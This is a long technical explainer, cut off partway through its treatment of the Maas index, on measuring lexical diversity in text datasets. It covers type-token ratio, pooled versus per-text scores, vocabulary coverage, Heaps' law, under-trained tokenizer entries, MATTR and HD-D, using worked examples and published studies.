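# Measuring lexical diversity in text datasets: vocabulary size, MTLD, distinct-n and n-gram similarity

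## What is lexical diversity, and what is counted when it is measured?

Lexical diversity is the variety of wording in a text or a collection of texts. A story that keeps introducing new words is more diverse than a story of the same length that repeats the same fifty. Linguists devised the older measures to describe the speech and writing of individual people, including language learners. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) now apply those measures, and several newer ones, to datasets of thousands or millions of texts. Often one language model has written the texts, which will be used to train another.

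Every measure of this kind counts something, and the result depends a good deal on what.

### Tokens, types and n-grams

In 1906 the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce pointed out that "word" has two senses. A printed page holds about twenty instances of "the", yet English has only one word "the". Peirce called the general word a type and each printed occurrence a token, and linguists still do. Take this sentence:

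*Anyhow, the dog saw the cats, but the cat saw the dog anyhow.*

Without punctuation, the sentence has 13 tokens, because every occurrence of a word counts. It has eight types: "Anyhow", "the", "dog", "saw", "cats", "but", "cat" and "anyhow". The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of types divided by the number of tokens, here 8/13, or 0.62, and it falls as words are repeated more.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If we ignore case, the sentence has 12 two-word runs, or bigrams, starting with "anyhow the", "the dog" and "dog saw". "The dog" and "saw the" each occur twice, so ten of the 12 are distinct. All 11 three-word runs are distinct. Repeats of longer runs are more informative, because a writer can easily repeat "the dog" by accident, while a repeated ten-word run is usually a quotation, a stock phrase or a copy.

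The count of eight types depends on the counting rules. Converting everything to lower case merges "Anyhow" with "anyhow", which leaves seven. Then reducing each word to its lemma, or dictionary form, merges "cats" with "cat" and turns "saw" into "see" (if the software recognises it as a verb), which leaves six. Without these changes, counting the commas and the full stop gives 16 tokens and ten types. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, do not choose one method as best. Punctuation helps a program find where clauses end, and capitals carry useful information for some tasks but get in the way of others.

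Language models use another unit, the subword. Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into subwords, which come from a fixed list that an algorithm has built from frequent letter sequences. It keeps most common English words whole and splits rarer ones. Jurafsky and Martin show that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a list of about 200,000 subwords, keeps "anyhow" whole after a space but splits "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence into "Any" and "how". If it keeps the other words whole, the example has 17 tokens and 11 types.

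| Counting rule | Tokens | Types | Types ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words as printed, no punctuation | 13 | 8 | 0.62 |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 13 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Lemmas, no punctuation | 13 | 6 | 0.46 |
| Words as printed, with punctuation | 16 | 10 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o subwords | 17 | 11 | 0.65 |

All five rules are defensible, but they give the same sentence scores ranging from 0.46 to 0.65. A gap that large between two datasets would look like a real difference in lexical diversity.

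Jurafsky and Martin now use "token" only for subwords and call running words "instances", whereas most work on lexical diversity keeps the older sense, in which a token is normally a word. The idea of a word also suits English better than some other languages. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and the Chinese for "Yao Ming reaches the finals" counts as three words under one segmentation standard and five under another.

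### Inside a text and across texts

Someone who reads a single essay will notice if it uses the word "crucial" eleven times, but can't tell from it whether a thousand essays each use the word once, in the same opening sentence.

Language models seem especially prone to repetition across texts. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on how model output varies, Dhingra (2026) concludes that current models tend to include several viewpoints in one answer at the expense of variation between answers. A single reply can therefore look broad even when ten replies to the same question all cover the same viewpoints.

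A dataset's score can depend on whether its texts are scored separately or together. A per-text score is the average of the individual texts' scores. A pooled score is the score of all the texts joined into one. Suppose a dataset consists of k copies of a text with n tokens and v types. The per-text type-token ratio (TTR) is v/n, however many copies there are. The pooled TTR is v/(kn), because each extra copy adds n tokens and no new types.

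*DialogWAE* (2018), a paper on chatbots, compared several models by sampling ten responses from each for every test conversation and computing the share of distinct words, both within each response and across all ten pooled together. On a set of everyday dialogues, an older model called HRED scored 0.935 per response and 0.093 pooled. The pooled score is a tenth of the per-response score, as it would be if all ten responses were identical. They almost certainly were, since all the randomness in the experiment came from a component that HRED lacked. The paper's new model scored lower than HRED per response (0.830), partly because its replies were nearly twice as long, but more than three times higher when the responses were pooled (0.327).

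Another way to measure diversity across texts is to compare every pair of texts and average their similarity, without pooling them. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which evaluates a range of diversity scores on news summaries, sorts most of them into two groups: average similarity between pairs of outputs, and variants of the type-token ratio computed on the joined outputs. Mean pairwise similarity hardly changes when an essay repeats itself. A pooled type-token ratio reflects repetition both within and across texts, so a low ratio alone doesn't show whether the individual texts are repetitive or just similar to each other.

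The distinction between per-text and pooled scores may explain part of a disagreement about AI-generated text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, lists seven studies that found such text less lexically diverse than human writing and two that found the opposite. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports a higher average TTR per document for model-written text in every dataset. Both findings could be true if a model avoids repeating itself within each document but produces documents that resemble one another. Differences in length could also be responsible, since shorter texts get higher ratios. Separating these explanations would require per-text and pooled scores on the same length-matched texts.

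### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, reviewed how ecology, economics, energy policy and other fields use the term "diversity" and found the same three properties underlying those uses. These properties apply to any collection whose elements fall into categories. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the elements are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another.

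Stirling argues that each property is necessary for diversity but none is sufficient. Variety alone is not enough, because twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than somewhat fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Disparity alone is not enough either, because an energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources could reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones.

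In a text, the elements are tokens (every word, counting repeats) and the categories are types (distinct words). Suppose two 100-word texts each use 20 types. The first uses every type five times, while the second uses one word 81 times and the other 19 once each. Both have the same variety and the same type-token ratio (TTR) of 0.20, but the first is more balanced, and only it could read like normal writing. Disparity is how much the types differ from one another, so a text that uses "glad", "tungsten" and "betray" has more of it than one that uses "glad", "happy" and "cheerful".

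Disparity also matters before counting begins. Stirling points out that we must decide which differences are large enough to separate categories before we can count them. Merging "cat" with "cats" is one such decision, as are the counting rules in the table above.

These properties can change in different directions as a dataset grows. In *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) ask whether more data means more diversity. Adding texts generally increases a measure of variety and at worst leaves it unchanged, but adding more of what is already common can lower a measure of balance. They also stress that wording is one dimension of diversity, alongside meaning, syntax, genre, dialect and the backgrounds of the people who wrote or labelled the texts, so a high lexical score does not show that a dataset is diverse in general.

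Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, used Stirling's scheme to examine what NLP researchers measure. They collected the 308 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, that had "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and were published between January 2019 and July 2024. They discarded 39 as irrelevant, and 188 of the remaining 269 quantified diversity. Those 188 papers use about 80 measures under more than 100 names, because some measures have several names. Some names also cover several measures. For example, "distinct-n" is a count of different n-grams in some papers and a ratio in others.

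Counting categories is the most common approach, used in 78 papers. Another 52 average the distance or similarity between pairs, and 43 use some relative of the type-token ratio, though some papers do more than one of these. Another 21 use entropy and similar formulas, which mix variety with balance, and three use pure balance measures. The scarcity of balance measures is strange in the study of words, because a handful of words like "the" and "of" fill a large share of any English text, and a count of types cannot show whether that share is normal.

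Estève and colleagues place the type-token family outside Stirling's scheme. Adding "The dog saw the cow" to the example sentence shows why, since it raises the number of lower-cased types from seven to eight but lowers the ratio from 0.54 to 0.44. It is hard to call TTR a measure of variety when it can fall as variety rises, and they suggest that the field should ask whether it measures diversity or some related property. Their sample leans towards papers that mention diversity in the title, but they also checked 100 papers that only use diversity-related words in the body and found no new kind of measure.

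### Why dataset builders measure it

People who build datasets have practical reasons to measure diversity. Instruction tuning trains a language model further on pairs of requests and good answers, and builders want to show that the requests vary. *HSS-Synth* (2026) compares instruction datasets on measures including MTLD, a relative of the TTR designed to resist the effect of text length, and its own humanities and social science data ranks second on MTLD. When a model writes the data, builders worry that it will rely on stock phrases. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) scores synthetic shopping queries for distinct bigrams and for overlap between queries, and finds that prompts with an instruction about syntax do best on both. Builders also remove repeats from the large text collections that models first train on. The pipeline in *FineWeb2* (2025) uses five-word runs to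 find clusters of similar documents and keeps one document from each. In *Olmo 3* (2025), removing near-duplicates and repeated passages shrank a corpus already free of exact copies from 12.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorised passages ten times less often.

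### Four test sets

A measure is easier to judge on data whose variety is obvious. Four artificial datasets of 1,000 texts each serve that purpose.

The copied set is one 500-word essay repeated 1,000 times, which makes 500,000 tokens. Each text is an ordinary essay on its own, and the repetition shows only when texts are compared. Heavy repetition also occurs in real datasets. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

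Every text in the template set reads "Write a poem about X", with a different noun for X each time, such as rain, tungsten or divorce. The 1,000 texts have five tokens each, or 5,000 in all, and the same four words make up four fifths of them. No text repeats a word, and no two texts are identical.

The paraphrase set states the same fact 1,000 times in very different words. If the fact is that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, one text might say so directly, and another might complain that tea in the Andes never comes out hot enough.

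Each text in the random-word set has 500 words, drawn at random from a 50,000-word dictionary in which every word is equally likely to be chosen. The set has 500,000 tokens, as many as the copied set, so each dictionary word appears about ten times. Its word frequencies are far more even than those in real writing, and the texts are gibberish.

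## What does the size of a vocabulary say about what a dataset covers?

The simplest score for any of these sets is its vocabulary size, the number of types in all its texts combined. The count alone can't show that a dataset covers a lot, because coverage depends on what the data is supposed to cover. Dataset builders still often report the count as a sign of broad coverage.

### Two kinds of coverage

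Vocabulary coverage measures how much of an outside reference a dataset's vocabulary includes. If the reference is a word list, such as a dictionary, coverage is the share of its words that occur in the dataset. If the reference is a text, coverage is the share of its words, counting repeats, that are in the dataset's vocabulary.

The two can differ widely. Take this reference text:

*The cat and the dog and the tapir ran to the river, and the dog swam.*

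The example text has 16 tokens but nine types, since "the" occurs five times, "and" three times and "dog" twice. A dataset containing only those three words covers 33% of the types and 63% of the tokens. A dataset containing only the other six covers 67% of the types but 38% of the tokens. The second dataset has twice the vocabulary, yet a reader who knew only its words would understand less of the text.

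The same gap appears at scale in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *TIDE* (2026) split the WikiText-103 training set into about 120 million subwords with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, which has 128,256 entries. Only 65,569 of them (51%) occurred at all. The rarest 30% of those occurred at most 20 times each and together make up no more than 0.15% of the running text. A dataset missing only these would cover 70% of WikiText's subword types and more than 99.8% of its running subwords.

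### Vocabulary grows with the amount of text

A longer text has more distinct words, but its later parts mostly repeat words from the earlier ones. Heaps' law describes this growth as V = K·N^b, where N is the number of tokens, V is the number of distinct words (types), and K and b are constants fitted to each collection, with b between 0 and 1. If K is 30 and b is 0.5, then 10,000 tokens contain 3,000 types and 1,000,000 tokens contain 30,000. The second text is 100 times longer but has only 10 times as many types, so its type-token ratio is lower.

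The law is an approximation. The review *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) reports that it typically holds over a few orders of magnitude, and that vocabulary growth slows further in very long texts because fewer common words remain unused.

So vocabularies can be compared only at equal token counts. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives approximate figures for three authors:

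| Author | Tokens | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conan Doyle (fiction) | 4,013,000 | 55,000 |
| Jane Austen | 601,000 | 14,000 |
| Charles Darwin | 356,000 | 15,600 |

Darwin used more distinct words than Austen in a much shorter collection, so his vocabulary is more varied than hers. Doyle's vocabulary is the largest, but he also wrote 11 times as many words as Darwin. At Doyle's length, Heaps' law would give Darwin about 52,000 types with b at 0.5 and about 67,000 with b at 0.6. Doyle's actual count falls between these estimates, so which of them ranks higher depends on b. A safer comparison is to count the types in several random samples of Doyle, each matching Darwin's length of 356,000 tokens.

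### The AttrPrompt study

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang et al., 2023) tests whether more varied prompts produce better synthetic training data. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote labelled texts for four topic-classification tasks with 23 to 50 topics each, covering New York Times articles, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and Stack Exchange questions.

Their baseline, SimPrompt, gave the model little more than the topic, for instance by asking for a news story about the federal budget. Their new method, AttrPrompt, added randomly chosen requirements, which for news were a subtopic, a length, a writing style and a continent. ChatGPT proposed the values and the researchers selected from them. They dropped any subtopic that ChatGPT judged to fit a neighbouring topic too, because it would produce ambiguous labels.

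Each method generated as many texts as the human-written training set contained, from 9,000 to 27,000. The researchers then trained the same classifier, BERT, a small language model, on each set and tested it on human-written texts.

They also scored the sets by average pairwise similarity (APS) and inter-sample n-gram frequency (INGF). INGF is based on word sequences across texts, and a higher value means more diversity.

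| Task | Training set | Vocabulary | APS, all pairs | APS, same topic | INGF | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Human | 70,800 | 0.122 | 0.358 | 7,618 | 83.8% |
| | SimPrompt | 20,600 | 0.135 | 0.568 | 5,277 | 75.5% |
| | AttrPrompt | 21,400 | 0.182 | 0.474 | 6,689 | 81.3% |
| Amazon | Human | 44,700 | 0.114 | 0.251 | 4,992 | 82.2% |
| | SimPrompt | 11,600 | 0.241 | 0.620 | 2,267 | 57.3% |
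| | AttrPrompt | 14,000 | 0.246 | 0.483 | 2,606 | 66.1% |
| Reddit | Human | 50,800 | 0.054 | 0.261 | 9,080 | 84.2% |
| | SimPrompt | 19,900 | 0.201 | 0.818 | 2,698 | 53.5% |
| | AttrPrompt | 25,400 | 0.122 | 0.474 | 3,995 | 63.3% |
| Stack Exchange | Human | 52,300 | 0.063 | 0.196 | 5,492 | 67.6% |
| | SimPrompt | 13,300 | 0.302 | 0.804 | 2,260 | 42.9% |
| | AttrPrompt | 17,800 | 0.114 | 0.375 | 2,464 | 49.0% |

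On all four tasks, the three sets rank in the same order by vocabulary size and by accuracy, but the sizes of the gains don't match. AttrPrompt's vocabulary was 34% larger than SimPrompt's on Stack Exchange and only 4% larger on news, yet accuracy rose by about six points on both.

This may be because a dataset can cover more subjects without many new words. In the news texts, for example, SimPrompt's stories about the federal budget were mostly about the United States, while AttrPrompt's also covered Germany, Mexico and Japan. The similarity scores reflect this difference only when texts on the same topic are compared. Over all pairs, AttrPrompt looks slightly less diverse than SimPrompt on news and Amazon, probably because its texts on different topics share styles and settings.

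The larger human vocabulary is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues matched the datasets by number of texts, not tokens. On news, the human vocabulary is 3.3 times AttrPrompt's. If b is 0.5, eleven times as much text would be enough to produce that gap. AttrPrompt's prompts specified a maximum of 150 words per story, so human articles of around a thousand words could account for most of it. Length is a less likely explanation for Amazon, where human reviews would have to be about ten times as long as the synthetic ones to produce the gap.

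Two other experiments support the idea that variety in content helped. When the researchers fixed one requirement, such as the writing style, and left the others random, accuracy usually fell. Combining the best single value of each requirement was also worse than mixing values at random. Adding AttrPrompt data to the human data raised accuracy on every task, by 1.7 to 9.3 points. Some of that gain may come from balance between topics. In the human Stack Exchange set, the most common topic had about 1,284 times as many texts as the rarest, whereas the synthetic sets had the same number for each topic.

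### Newer comparisons of human and model vocabularies

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, dealt with the length problem by fitting Heaps' law. They took Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with human answers, and had 12 language models answer the same requests. The fitted constants give these vocabularies at three lengths:

| Source | K | b | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
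|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.51 | 0.618 | 890 | 3,700 | 63,700 |
| GPT-4o | 21.00 | 0.557 | 980 | 3,500 | 45,800 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.26 | 0.531 | 1,110 | 3,800 | 43,400 |

All 12 models had a larger K and a smaller b than the humans. Their fitted curves therefore start above the human curve and drop below it somewhere between about 650 and 12,000 tokens, so the models would appear to have larger vocabularies in a comparison of short samples.

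Comparing the complete sets would also be misleading, because GPT-4o's answers are longer, averaging 217 tokens against 79 for humans. Over about 13,500 answers each, the fitted curves predict roughly 83,000 types for GPT-4o and 66,000 for humans, even though the human vocabulary is 39% larger when both are measured at a million tokens.

Individual texts can show a different pattern from whole datasets. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reports an average of 249 types per model-written text and 131 per human-written text. The model texts were longer, at 466 tokens against 273, but length doesn't explain the whole difference, because the human writers would have reached only about 223 types at 466 tokens even if they had kept adding new words at the same rate.

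Different models also have different vocabularies. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human writers used about twice as many dictionary entries as any one model, but a sample drawn from all the models' texts together was more diverse than the human sample. Using several models may therefore widen the vocabulary of synthetic data.

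### What inflates the count

A program that counts types treats every new string as a new word. The misspelling "recieve" adds one, and so does each new product code, web address, scrap of page markup or word in another language. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found words from 12 languages other than English in a random sample of 25 rare strings from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, although 99.7% of its documents are in English. It also found many strings in decorative Unicode lettering, which a program counts separately from the same words in ordinary letters.

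Models can also inflate a vocabulary. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) asked students and language models for words they associated with five American cities. Google's Gemini 2.5 came closest to the students on measures of word diversity, but much of its variety came from compounds such as "wallet-emptying" and "gumbo-scented". The researchers' software removed punctuation, so each compound became a single new word. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, also enlarged the vocabulary. At high settings, some answers contained odd symbols and fragments of other languages, and the researchers had to request those answers again.

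Fast vocabulary growth can be a bad sign. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) compared human-written medical abstracts with imitations by GPT-Neo, an early family of open models. The imitations gained new words faster, and those from the smallest models gained them fastest. One possible reason is that weaker models produce more malformed words.

A common remedy is to count only words that occur in several different texts. This removes most typing errors and codes, but also some real rare words.

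### What the count ignores

Vocabulary size doesn't reflect how often each word occurs. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models for a story with no further instructions. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, and 51.2% contained "lighthouse". The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. At that rate, "Elias" occurs about 31,000 times in the collection's 12.8 million words, but it adds one word to the vocabulary, as it would if it occurred once.

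Frequency matters for coverage too. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared four web corpora with the wording of standard test questions for language models. All four contained nearly all the words in the tests, so coverage could not separate them. The researchers instead computed a score called unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) · log P(w)

Here Q(w) is the share of word w in the test and P(w) is its share in the corpus. With base-2 logarithms, a word that makes up a thousandth of the corpus contributes about 10 bits, and one that makes up a millionth contributes about 20, each weighted by the word's share of the test. A low total means that the words in the test are common in the corpus.

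Kim and colleagues then trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text from each corpus. On every test, the corpora with lower cross-entropy produced more accurate models. Selecting documents to lower cross-entropy on seven target tests raised accuracy on those tests by about 14 percentage points for each bit of reduction. Average accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, so the gain came from matching the target tests, not from generally better data.

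The count also does not distinguish between senses of a word. "Bank" adds one word to the count whether a dataset uses it only for places that hold money or also for the side of a river.

### Vocabulary that a model barely sees

A tokenizer's list of subwords is also a vocabulary, and a model's training data may cover it poorly. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) studies under-trained tokens, which occur rarely or never in training. When one appears in a prompt, the model may produce garbled or invented text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2.

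Such tokens exist because developers often build the tokenizer on one collection of text and train the model on another. The developers of GPT-NeoX used The Pile for both, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in that model. OLMo v1.7 reused the tokenizer with different training data and had 178.

To find these tokens, Land and Bartolo looked at the numbers a model stores for each one. Training barely changes those numbers for a token that never appears, so they stay small or keep a recognisable pattern. They then prompted the model to repeat each suspect token, and confirmed it as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. In most models, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the list. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) used a different test on stored numbers and flagged about 6,000 tokens, or 3.87% of the list, in a model from Alibaba's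 Qwen family.

Some under-trained tokens are leftovers from building the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, joins frequent neighbouring pieces into longer ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. Once "glimpse" has its own entry, the fragment "impse" is rarely needed. *MinGram* (2026) found it just six times in a training corpus. Developers can remove such entries by checking the vocabulary against data. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) ran a billion tokens of mostly Indian-language text through a cut-down tokenizer and dropped 2,372 entries that never occurred.

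These cases show the weakness of counting a word as covered if it occurs once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 50,063 of the 50,277 entries in the matching tokenizer (99.6%) occur at least once in the roughly 300 billion tokens of The Pile. But a model gets almost no training on a token that occurs only once in 300 billion. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences, such as 100 or 1,000, would make the figure more informative.

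### Counting distinct words in web-scale data

Counting types exactly requires a list of every distinct word seen so far, and for web text that list can outgrow a computer's memory. Elazar and colleagues audited ten corpora, more than 35 terabytes in total, on one machine with 882 gigabytes of memory. They counted exactly when there were few enough possible values, as with document lengths. For words and n-grams they used hashing, in which a formula assigns each string to a slot in a table of fixed size. The table saves memory by not storing the strings, but two different strings sometimes share a slot and are counted as one.

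| Corpus | Tokens | Estimated distinct words | Distinct ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 7.8 billion | 89 million | 1.1% |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 29.6 billion | 555 million | 1.9% |
| C4 | 153.6 billion | 759 million | 0.5% |
| RedPajama | 1,024 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.2% |

Large English dictionaries have a few hundred thousand entries, so nearly all of these "words" are names, numbers, errors, foreign strings and other strings that dictionaries don't list. The estimates for the two largest corpora, mC4-en and The Stack, are 4,290,392,741 and 4,294,966,820. Both are just below 2^32 (4,294,967,296), which suggests that the table had run out of slots and that the true counts are higher.

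Longer sequences are even harder to count. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name, reports 40.2 billion different 13-word sequences in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The most frequent was a row of dashes, which occurred 11 million times.

A program that needs only the number of distinct words can estimate it with a sketch, a small summary of the data. HyperLogLog, a popular sketch, turns each word into a random-looking string of bits and records the longest run of zeros at the start of any string. A run of 20 zeros occurs about once per million distinct words, so the longest run gives an estimate of how many there were. Repeats have no effect, because the same word always produces the same bits. Splitting the words into 16,384 groups and combining the results gives a typical error below 1%, using about 12 kilobytes of memory.

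Reading only a sample of the documents takes even less compute, but it misses the rare words that make up most of a vocabulary, so it works better for frequent terms. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) uses samples to find spam and similar pollution in Chinese web text, without trying to reconstruct the full vocabulary.

### The four test sets

The vocabularies of three of the test sets are easy to work out. Suppose the essay in the copied set has 250 types. The bottom row shows ordinary text with the constants used above, K = 30 and b = 0.5.

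| Set | Types in 5,000 tokens | Types in 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 250 | 250 |
| Template | 1,004 | (set has only 5,000 tokens) |
| Random-word | about 4,760 | about 49,998 |
| Ordinary text | about 2,100 | about 21,200 |

The copied set contains only one essay's vocabulary, so the count makes the repetition clear. The template set has 1,000 nouns and four other words, about half the vocabulary of ordinary text of its length. The random-word set is gibberish, but it contains all but about two of the dictionary's 50,000 words, more than twice the vocabulary of ordinary text.

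The paraphrase set's vocabulary depends on the length of its sentences. If its 1,000 sentences had 15 words each, the set would have 15,000 tokens and perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 types, which is normal for that much prose. A reader could not tell from the vocabulary size that all the sentences state the same fact.

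## Why does the share of distinct words fall as a text gets longer?

The type-token ratio (TTR), which is vocabulary size divided by text length, falls as a text gets longer because vocabulary grows more slowly than the text. Dividing by length therefore overcorrects when comparing texts of different lengths.

Heaps' law gives the size of the fall. Dividing both sides of V = K·N^b by N gives:

TTR = K·N^(b−1)

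Because b is less than 1, the exponent is negative. With K at 30 and b at 0.5, the TTR falls from 0.30 at 10,000 tokens to 0.03 at 1,000,000, even though the writing hasn't changed. Doubling the text lowers the ratio by 29%.

With the same constants, 30% of the first 10,000 tokens are words that have not appeared before, but after that point only about 15% of further tokens are new. Each later stretch has a smaller share of new words than the text before it and so pulls the overall ratio down. (These constants only suit long texts. Below 900 tokens they would give more types than tokens.)

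When the shorter text has the larger vocabulary, as with Darwin and Austen, the difference in length can't explain the result. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) reports that in the first US presidential debate of 2016, Donald Trump used 1,273 types in 8,402 tokens, while Hillary Clinton used 1,398 types in 6,328 tokens. More often the shorter text has the smaller vocabulary and the higher ratio of types to tokens, and length alone could explain both. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares single books with collections of eight million words, and attributes the books' higher ratios to their smaller size.

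Researchers have worked on this problem for more than a century, as Bestgen (2023) notes in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*. Most of their solutions are of a few types.

### Cutting every text to one length

The simplest fix is to take the same number of tokens from each text. This works, but the length of the shortest text limits how much of the others can be used. If one chatbot answer has 60 words, the comparison can use only 60 words of every other answer.

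Treffers-Daller and colleagues (2018) recommended counting the types in an equal-length section from the middle of each essay. They reported that this count separated learners' proficiency levels slightly better than the TTR or Guiraud's index, which divides types by the square root of tokens. Bestgen (2024) rejects that conclusion in *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity*. At one fixed length, all three measures are the same count divided by different constants, so none can separate the levels better than the others.

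### Averaging over short stretches

Mean segmental type-token ratio (MSTTR) cuts the text into consecutive segments, usually of 50 tokens, and averages their type-token ratios. It discards any leftover tokens at the end and counts a word as repeated only if it occurs more than once in the same segment.

Moving-average TTR (MATTR) removes the fixed boundaries by sliding a window along the text one token at a time. For a text of N tokens and a window of n, the formula is:

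MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_(N−n+1)) / (n × (N−n+1))

Here V₁ is the number of types in the first window, V₂ the number in the second, and so on. The sentence about the tapir from the previous section makes a small example:

*The cat and the dog and the tapir ran to the river, and the dog swam.*

The example text has nine types (distinct words) in 16 tokens, so its type-token ratio (TTR) is 0.56. The moving-average TTR (MATTR) is the mean TTR over all windows of a fixed length. A text of 16 tokens has 12 windows of five tokens. The first, "the cat and the dog", has four types. The third, "and the dog and the", has three types, and the fifth, "dog and the tapir ran", has five. The 12 counts add up to 52, so MATTR is 52/(12 × 5), or 0.87.

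Writing the sentence twice gives a text of 32 tokens with the same nine types. The table includes HD-D and Maas, two measures discussed below.

| Measure | Sentence once | Sentence twice |
|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| MSTTR (segments of 5) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MATTR (window of 5) | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| HD-D (samples of 5) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Maas (lower = more diverse) | 0.17 | 0.24 |

When a text is followed by a copy of itself, its TTR halves but its MATTR barely changes. MATTR is designed to stay stable as a text gets longer, but it also fails to reflect the repetition here, because repeats further apart than its window don't affect the score.

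MATTR also weights the words in a text unequally. With a window of n tokens, the first and last tokens appear in only one window each, while a token in the middle appears in n windows. *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (Bestgen, 2025) illustrates this with a five-token text in which one word occurs once and another four times. With a window of three, MATTR is 0.44 if the single word is at either end and 0.67 if it is in the middle. In an artificial text of 200 tokens with 48 words that occur once, the score ranges from 0.10 to 0.34 depending only on where those words are.

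Real essays are less extreme, but Bestgen found that words used only once were concentrated at the ends of some learners' texts and in the middle of others. He therefore recommends MATTR for tracking how diversity changes along a long text and prefers HD-D for a single overall score.

MATTR also requires a choice of window size, and scores from different windows are not comparable. On the tapir sentence, widening the window from five tokens to eight lowers MATTR from 0.87 to 0.78. Covington's *MATTR User Manual* (2007) suggests 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition, and a window as long as the shortest text for estimating a writer's vocabulary. Language-learning researchers usually use 50. R Documentation's *MATTR* page gives 100 as the default in koRpus, a text-analysis package. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which compares model-written texts with human ones in English and Czech,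 also uses 100.

### Drawing random samples

Another family of measures draws tokens at random from the whole text. The best known is D, which a program called vocd calculates. Lognostics' *D Tools Manual* describes the procedure in a similar program. It takes 100 random samples of 35 tokens and computes their average TTR, then does the same for 36 tokens, 37 tokens and so on up to 50. This gives 16 points on a falling curve. The program then looks for the value of D that makes the following formula fit those points best:

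TTR = (D/N) × (√(1 + 2N/D) − 1)

Here N is the sample size. Between 35 and 50 tokens, the curve falls from 0.78 to 0.73 if D is 50, and from 0.87 to 0.83 if D is 100. A higher D means a more diverse text. The method assumes that one family of curves suits every text. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same text can give slightly different results.

McCarthy and Jarvis (2007), in *vocd: A theoretical and empirical evaluation*, showed that the curve-fitting is a roundabout way of estimating something a program can calculate exactly. Their alternative, HD-D, gives the average TTR of every possible sample of 42 tokens from a text:

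HD-D = (1/42) × Σ [1 − C(N−f, 42) / C(N, 42)]

The sum runs over all types, f is how often a type occurs in the text, and C(N, 42) is the number of ways to choose 42 tokens from N. The fraction is the chance that a sample misses the type, so the bracket is the chance that it includes the type at least once. Adding these chances gives the expected number of types in a sample, and dividing by 42 turns that into a ratio.

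The tapir sentence is too short for samples of 42 tokens, so we can use samples of five. "The" occurs five times in 16 tokens and has an 89% chance of appearing in a sample. "Cat" occurs once and has a 31% chance. The chances for all nine types add up to 4.02, and dividing by the sample size of five gives a score of 0.80. HD-D and D usually correlate at well above 0.90.

HD-D ignores word order, which matters because words in real texts cluster by topic. Country names, for example, bunch together when a debate turns to foreign policy. Labbé and colleagues compared random draws from Trump's side of the first 2024 debate with the number of types Trump had used by each point. Around the middle of the text, the random draws contained over 10% more types. Shrinking a long text by random sampling and comparing it with a short text left whole therefore favors the long text.

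Their remedy splits the vocabulary into general words, which appear as they would in a random draw, and topic words, which arrive at a steady rate as the speaker moves through subjects. In the best fit for Trump's side of that debate, 27% of the types were topic words. On this model, Trump would have used 1,062 types in a text as long as Joe Biden's, 11% fewer than Biden's actual 1,193. Random sampling alone would give Trump about 1,090, or 9% fewer.

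### Correcting with logarithms

The Maas index works on the whole text and needs no samples or windows:

a² = (log N − log V) / (log N)²

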